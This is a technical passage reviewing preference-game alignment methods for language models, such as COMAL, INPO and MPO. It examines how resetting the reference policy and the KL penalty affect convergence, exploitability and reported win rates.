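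Too strong a pull toward the average can stop progress. In Savcı's simulations of larger games, a large β made the policy and its average agree before either reached the equilibrium, and exploitability stopped falling at about 0.1. The largest safe β shrank as the number of actions grew. His default of 0.02 was safe for games of up to about ten actions, far fewer than the number of possible responses to a prompt. Optimistic updates without the average converged in the same games, so the average hindered convergence there.

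His main argument for averaging concerns neural networks, where an outdated reference can pull the policy back toward old mistakes. A reference that resets every K steps is up to K steps old and K/2 steps old on average. A moving average that gives the newest parameters a weight of ρ has a constant average age of about 1/ρ steps. In his experiments, the chance that a policy collapsed into an easily exploited one depended on the reference's maximum age, not its average age.

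When the reference policy was about 100 steps old on average under both methods, resetting it every 200 steps led to collapse in 10 of 40 training runs, while using a moving average led to none. Resetting every 100 steps removes most of this disadvantage, and the two methods collapsed about equally often over the full range of settings that Savcı tried. The evidence therefore supports averaging as a safer default, but does not show that it has better peak performance. The evidence comes from board games and small simulated environments, not from language models.

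These results seem to conflict with the advice to keep the reference fixed until each round has converged. In the exact theory, waiting longer never hurts, because the policy settles at the penalized equilibrium. With a neural network and noisy gradients, however, a strong pull toward an old reference can outweigh the learning signal. A developer who resets the reference therefore has to choose an interval long enough for the penalty to damp the cycling but short enough to avoid this problem.

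Divergence-regularized discounted aggregation (DRDA), a method published in 2025, works in separate rounds and, like COMAL, uses the resting point of each round as the next reference. It also covers games with more than two players and hidden information. Under its convergence theorem, any limit of the rounds is an exact Nash equilibrium. The argument above gives a stronger result for two-player preference games with a finite set of responses, where exactly solved rounds always have a limit.

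## What experiments with language models show

In the three-response game, researchers can calculate whether moving the reference removes the bias. In a simulation of that game by Liu and colleagues, COMAL, which reset its reference every 25 steps, approached the true equilibrium over 5,000 steps, while INPO, which kept its reference fixed, settled on a different policy. Researchers can't do this calculation for a language model, because it requires finding the best possible opponent among all policies, so they train several models and have a judge compare their responses. Models trained with a moving reference win most of these comparisons, but better optimization could also produce the margins by which they win.

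### One reset in a small model

In 2024, Liu and colleagues trained the language model Qwen2-1.5B on 64,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. They split the prompts into six subsets and used one per iteration, so one round through all the prompts took six iterations. For each prompt, the current model wrote five responses, an 8-billion-parameter preference model compared every pair, and the researchers trained the model on the best and worst responses. The longest runs lasted 42 iterations, or seven rounds.

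For the first two rounds, COMAL was the same as INPO with the weaker penalty, τ ≈ 0.0007. At the start of the third round, Liu and colleagues reset the reference to the current model and made the penalty five times stronger. They describe no later reset, so the experiment tests only one, whereas the convergence theorem requires many resets.

The preference model that labeled the training data also judged the results on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. The table shows how often COMAL won.

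| COMAL against | Best checkpoints | Final checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| INPO, weaker penalty | 51.3% | 56.8% |
| INPO, stronger penalty | 55.2% | 58.4% |
| Iterative IPO (no pull toward μ) | 55.9% | 54.5% |
| Starting model | 74.5% | 74.5% |

A win rate near one half has a standard error of about 1.8 points here. COMAL's lead over the best weak-penalty INPO model is therefore small enough to be sampling noise, while the other leads are at least 2.5 standard errors. These standard errors account only for the choice of prompts. Two training runs with the same settings can also differ, and the tables include no repeated runs.

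The lead over weak-penalty INPO is larger at the end of training mainly because INPO got worse. Its win rate against the starting model fell from 73.7% at its best checkpoint to 68.6% at its last. Errors in the preference model cannot explain this decline, since the same model labeled the training data and judged the win rates. Overfitting to the training prompts, accumulated noise, or cycling could explain it. Bias is a less likely cause because π_τ stays fixed during training, so bias would more naturally produce a plateau than a decline.

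Even the clear leads cannot be attributed to the reset alone, because the penalty changed at the same time. Separating their effects would require a run that strengthened the penalty after two rounds but kept the original reference. INPO with the stronger penalty is a poor substitute because it used that penalty from the beginning.

### Two resets in larger models

For the 2026 version of the paper, Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B for 18 iterations. They updated COMAL's reference every six iterations, so two updates could affect training. The judge again matched the source of the training labels, which was now an equal mixture of two Bradley–Terry reward models.

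| COMAL against | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 90.4% | 90.7% |
| IPO, one round | 78.4% | 78.6% |
| Iterative IPO | 60.2% | 56.9% |
| INPO | 64.2% | 57.9% |

The Qwen comparison of COMAL with INPO is the best controlled of these tests. Both methods used the same penalty and step size throughout and were meant to differ only in the reference. COMAL leads by more than four standard errors.

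When the reference was first reset on Llama, the penalty also became fifty times stronger. Without the stronger penalty, INPO and iterative IPO deteriorated quickly from the seventh iteration. INPO with the strong penalty from the start was stable but learned little, and COMAL beat it 86% of the time. The experiments lack a control run that started with the weak penalty and switched to the strong one while keeping the original reference.

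The judge also limits what the experiment can reveal about cycles. If its two reward models give scores r₁ and r₂, then

P(y ≻ y') = ½ σ(r₁(y) − r₁(y')) + ½ σ(r₂(y) − r₂(y'))

with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Because σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x), this probability exceeds ½ exactly when r₁(y) + r₂(y) is greater than r₁(y') + r₂(y'). The sum of the scores thus ranks all the responses, and majority preferences cannot form a cycle. Liu and colleagues chose a mixture to imitate annotators who disagree, and they are right that a single Bradley–Terry model cannot in general reproduce it. Yet the response with the highest total still beats every other, so plain self-play with small, exact steps would find the true equilibrium.

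Iterative IPO is an informative baseline because, like plain self-play, it has no permanent pull toward μ, so with this judge its target is also the true equilibrium. If bias were the main thing limiting INPO on Qwen, iterative IPO should have beaten it clearly, but it won only 50.4% of the time. COMAL beat both by similar margins, which suggests that at least part of its advantage comes from something other than a less biased target.

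Liu and colleagues argue that COMAL's gain does not come solely from a looser constraint, because iterative IPO restrains the policy even less and still loses to COMAL. But iterative IPO could also lose because an intermediate constraint works best. Suppose one response keeps a constant lead of d in win rate over another. Over 18 exact iterations with ητ = ⅓, INPO adds 3.0ηd to the leading response's log-odds against the other, COMAL adds 8.2ηd and iterative IPO adds 18ηd. INPO with the same η and a penalty about a third as strong would also add 8.2ηd. If such a run matched COMAL, the moving reference would have had no benefit beyond weakening the penalty.

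GPT-4, which took no part in training, judged the same models on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

| | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.0 | 21.3 | 14.7 | 22.3 |
| INPO | 51.6 | 41.0 | 39.8 | 62.2 |
| Iterative IPO | 50.6 | 43.8 | 42.9 | 64.5 |
| COMAL | 53.5 | 41.3 | 42.2 | 63.0 |

COMAL scores 0.3 to 2.4 points higher than INPO, but lower than iterative IPO in three of the four columns. Liu and colleagues note that Arena-Hard's fixed opponent does not match COMAL's objective, and that they compare COMAL's final checkpoint with iterative IPO's best one. Repeated preference training, which all three methods share, produced nearly all of the improvement over the starting model.

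The results are more reassuring about drift. The Llama model scored 77.0 on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K before training, 77.5 after COMAL and 73.0 after INPO. On the reasoning benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, its score fell from 66.4 to 63.3 with COMAL and to 61.7 with INPO. Resetting the reference twice therefore reduced general ability no more than keeping it fixed did, though these runs were short.

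### MPO's safety training

Wang and colleagues tested MPO on a narrower task. They trained Gemma-2B to give safer responses, using prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-Harmless and a preference model of the same size. After each of three rounds, they replaced the opponent and the reference with the current model. A separate public model then assigned each response a cost, with lower costs for safer responses. The last column of the table shows results for MPO-RT, a variant that subtracts the KL penalty from the reward instead of adding it to the loss.

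| | MPO, PKU-SafeRLHF | MPO, HH-Harmless | MPO-RT, PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.37 | 11.33 | 6.37 |
| Round 1 | −3.76 | 4.93 | 4.36 |
| Round 2 | −8.96 | −0.87 | 0.83 |
| Round 3 | −11.38 | −3.86 | −4.81 |
| MPO without self-play | −4.18 | 6.41 | |

GPT-4o's judgments agreed with the cost model's. GPT-4o preferred the third-round model on 79.5% of questions and the starting model on 9.6%. These percentages are consistent with a test of 83 questions. With that many questions, the standard error of the 79.5% figure would be about 4.4 points, far too small to cast doubt on the improvement.

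More than half of the improvement on PKU-SafeRLHF came in the first round, before the reference changed. The run without self-play used as many prompts as all three rounds combined, but its final cost was only slightly below the cost after the first round. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model can overfit to a fixed opponent. The policy may also have already moved about as far from the reference as the KL penalty allows. Replacing both the opponent and the reference allowed further improvement, but this comparison cannot separate their effects.

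Wang and colleagues tested an ablation that keeps the reference fixed throughout training, and report that it performs significantly worse than standard MPO. This is their paper's most direct test of a fixed reference, but it doesn't include a run with a weaker penalty. In the two-response game, three rounds at MPO's penalty of 0.2 give the same policy as a single solve at about 0.07. A fixed-reference run at 0.2 could therefore perform worse simply because that penalty is too strong for a single solve.

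The two versions of MPO differ more in their results than many published methods do. Wang and colleagues call MPO-RT theoretically equivalent to MPO, yet it ended at −4.81, barely better than MPO without self-play. They used a penalty ten times weaker for MPO-RT, which should reduce the bias, so bias is unlikely to explain the worse result. How gradient training handles the penalty apparently mattered more.

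They also trained Llama-3-8B for four rounds on 30,000 general prompts. Its average score on six benchmarks, including instruction following, reasoning and mathematics, rose from 33.16 to 33.95. Three quarters of this small gain came in the first round, again before the first reset. The gain is weak evidence about distance from a preference equilibrium because the benchmarks score answers to set tasks, not preferences between responses.

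### Gains without a new target

Zhou and colleagues' language-model experiment suggests how much optimization alone can contribute. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on PKU-SafeRLHF for 10 epochs with each of six methods. Another Gemma 2 model of the same size supplied the training preferences and judged the results. For each method, they selected the two checkpoints that won most often against the reference, so the table gives ranges.

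| Method | Reference | Win rate against μ | EGPO's win rate against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGPO | fixed | 76.9–77.4% | |
| MPO | moving | 70.2–71.9% | 50.6–53.1% |
| Nash-MD | fixed | 72.8–72.9% | 53.3–56.0% |
| Mirror descent | fixed | 71.8–72.8% | 56.4–57.9% |
| Online IPO | fixed | 66.3–66.8% | 64.8–66.2% |
| Nash-MD-PG | fixed | 55.1–55.2% | 73.6–74.2% |

EGPO and mirror descent both seek a regularized equilibrium with a fixed reference. EGPO won about 57% of comparisons with mirror descent, close to COMAL's 57.9% against INPO on Qwen. A lead of that size can therefore arise even when neither method removes the bias from regularization.

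Implementation made an even larger difference. Nash-MD-PG takes policy-gradient steps on the Nash-MD objective, while the version listed as Nash-MD minimizes a form of the IPO loss. Nash-MD beat Nash-MD-PG about 70% of the time. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to their loss, which avoids an inner minimization problem, but the two versions also used different training code.

MPO, the only method with a moving reference, beat every fixed-reference method except EGPO. This is weak evidence for moving the reference, because MPO also differs from the others in its loss and code. It is also weak evidence about convergence, because MPO's practical version freezes the opponent within each round.

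In earlier experiments with Nash-MD, performance improved even though the target was no closer to the true equilibrium in theory. Munos and colleagues trained a model to summarize posts and varied the weight of the reference policy in the opponent mixture. Weights of 0.125 to 0.375 did best. But Nash-MD converges to π_τ only if this weight is zero. In the three-response game with μ = (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and τ = 0.1, raising the weight from 0 to 0.25 makes Nash-MD converge to a more exploitable policy, with exploitability rising from 0.029 to about 0.054. A positive weight therefore probably helped by making training more stable or by providing a more useful opponent.

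### Few signs of cycles

Zhou and colleagues write that their preference model behaves non-transitively, because MPO beats Nash-MD directly but beats the reference less often than Nash-MD does. Both methods beat the reference, so the results don't form a cycle. These win rates can't come from a single Bradley–Terry score for each trained model, but averaging over many prompts can produce them even if every individual preference follows a Bradley–Terry model.

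The win rates in their table put the methods in a consistent order: EGPO, MPO, Nash-MD, mirror descent, online IPO, Nash-MD-PG and the reference. The comparisons in both versions of COMAL also contain no cycle. Individual responses could still form cycles on some prompts, and models outside the tables could beat the winners. But these experiments give no direct evidence that a moving reference helped by resolving cyclic preferences.

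### Resets when the reward is fixed

Developers also reset the reference policy outside preference games. NVIDIA's *ProRL* (2025), a method for long reinforcement-learning runs on reasoning tasks, combines these resets with a KL penalty. Its rewards do not depend on an opponent.

With a fixed reward r(y), k exactly solved rounds, with the reference policy reset after each, give a policy proportional to μ(y) exp(k r(y)/τ). A single round with penalty τ/k gives the same policy. Resets change the path to that policy, and several small changes may be easier to learn by gradient training than one large change. Any such advantage can carry over to preference games, but success with a fixed reward is not evidence that resets lead to an equilibrium, because a fixed reward involves no opponent and so no cycling between strategies.

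### Measuring exploitability in a language model

Testing a policy against an opponent gives only a lower bound on the policy's exploitability. On Qwen, COMAL beats the INPO model 57.9% of the time, so the INPO model's exploitability is at least about 0.08 under that judge. On Llama, the bound is 0.14. No other model in these comparisons beats COMAL, so its lower bound is zero, but an untested opponent might beat it by as much as COMAL beats INPO.

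A policy can beat another in a direct comparison and still be more exploitable. In the three-response game, a policy that always produces response a beats one that always produces response c 80% of the time, but its exploitability is 0.4, compared with 0.3 for the other policy.

The lower bound for INPO also applies to the trained model, which may be far from π_τ. An opponent π beats π_τ by at most τ KL(π, μ), which limits how much of COMAL's lead the bias could explain. If INPO had reached π_τ, with τ ≈ 0.00067, COMAL's lead of 7.9 points on Qwen would require an average KL divergence of at least 118 between COMAL's model and the original reference. For the Llama models, the threshold is 213. If the divergence is below the threshold, INPO cannot have reached π_τ, and incomplete optimization explains part of the lead. Researchers can estimate these divergences by sampling responses from COMAL's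 model and comparing their log-probabilities under that model and the reference.

Another test of convergence to π_τ needs no additional training. At this penalty, an opponent that submits the best of 1,000 samples from μ beats π_τ at most 50.5% of the time. If the same opponent wins clearly more often against fresh responses from the INPO model, the model has not converged to π_τ.

Researchers could search for a stronger opponent by freezing each finished model and training a rival to beat it, with the win rate as the reward. The rival's win rate would still give only a lower bound on exploitability, since a better rival might exist. But if rivals with the same training budget won 60% of the time against a fixed-reference model and only 52% against one trained with resets, that would be much better evidence of lower exploitability than the models' win rates against each other.

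Such a test would also need to control for length. Preference models can favor long responses, and in the 2024 experiments Liu and colleagues saw iterative IPO's responses lengthen rapidly after the first round. A rival that wins mainly by writing more exposes a real weakness under that preference model, but people might not share the model's preference. To attribute a difference to bias, researchers would also need several training runs for each method and the control missing from the COMAL and MPO experiments, which is a fixed reference with a suitably weaker penalty.
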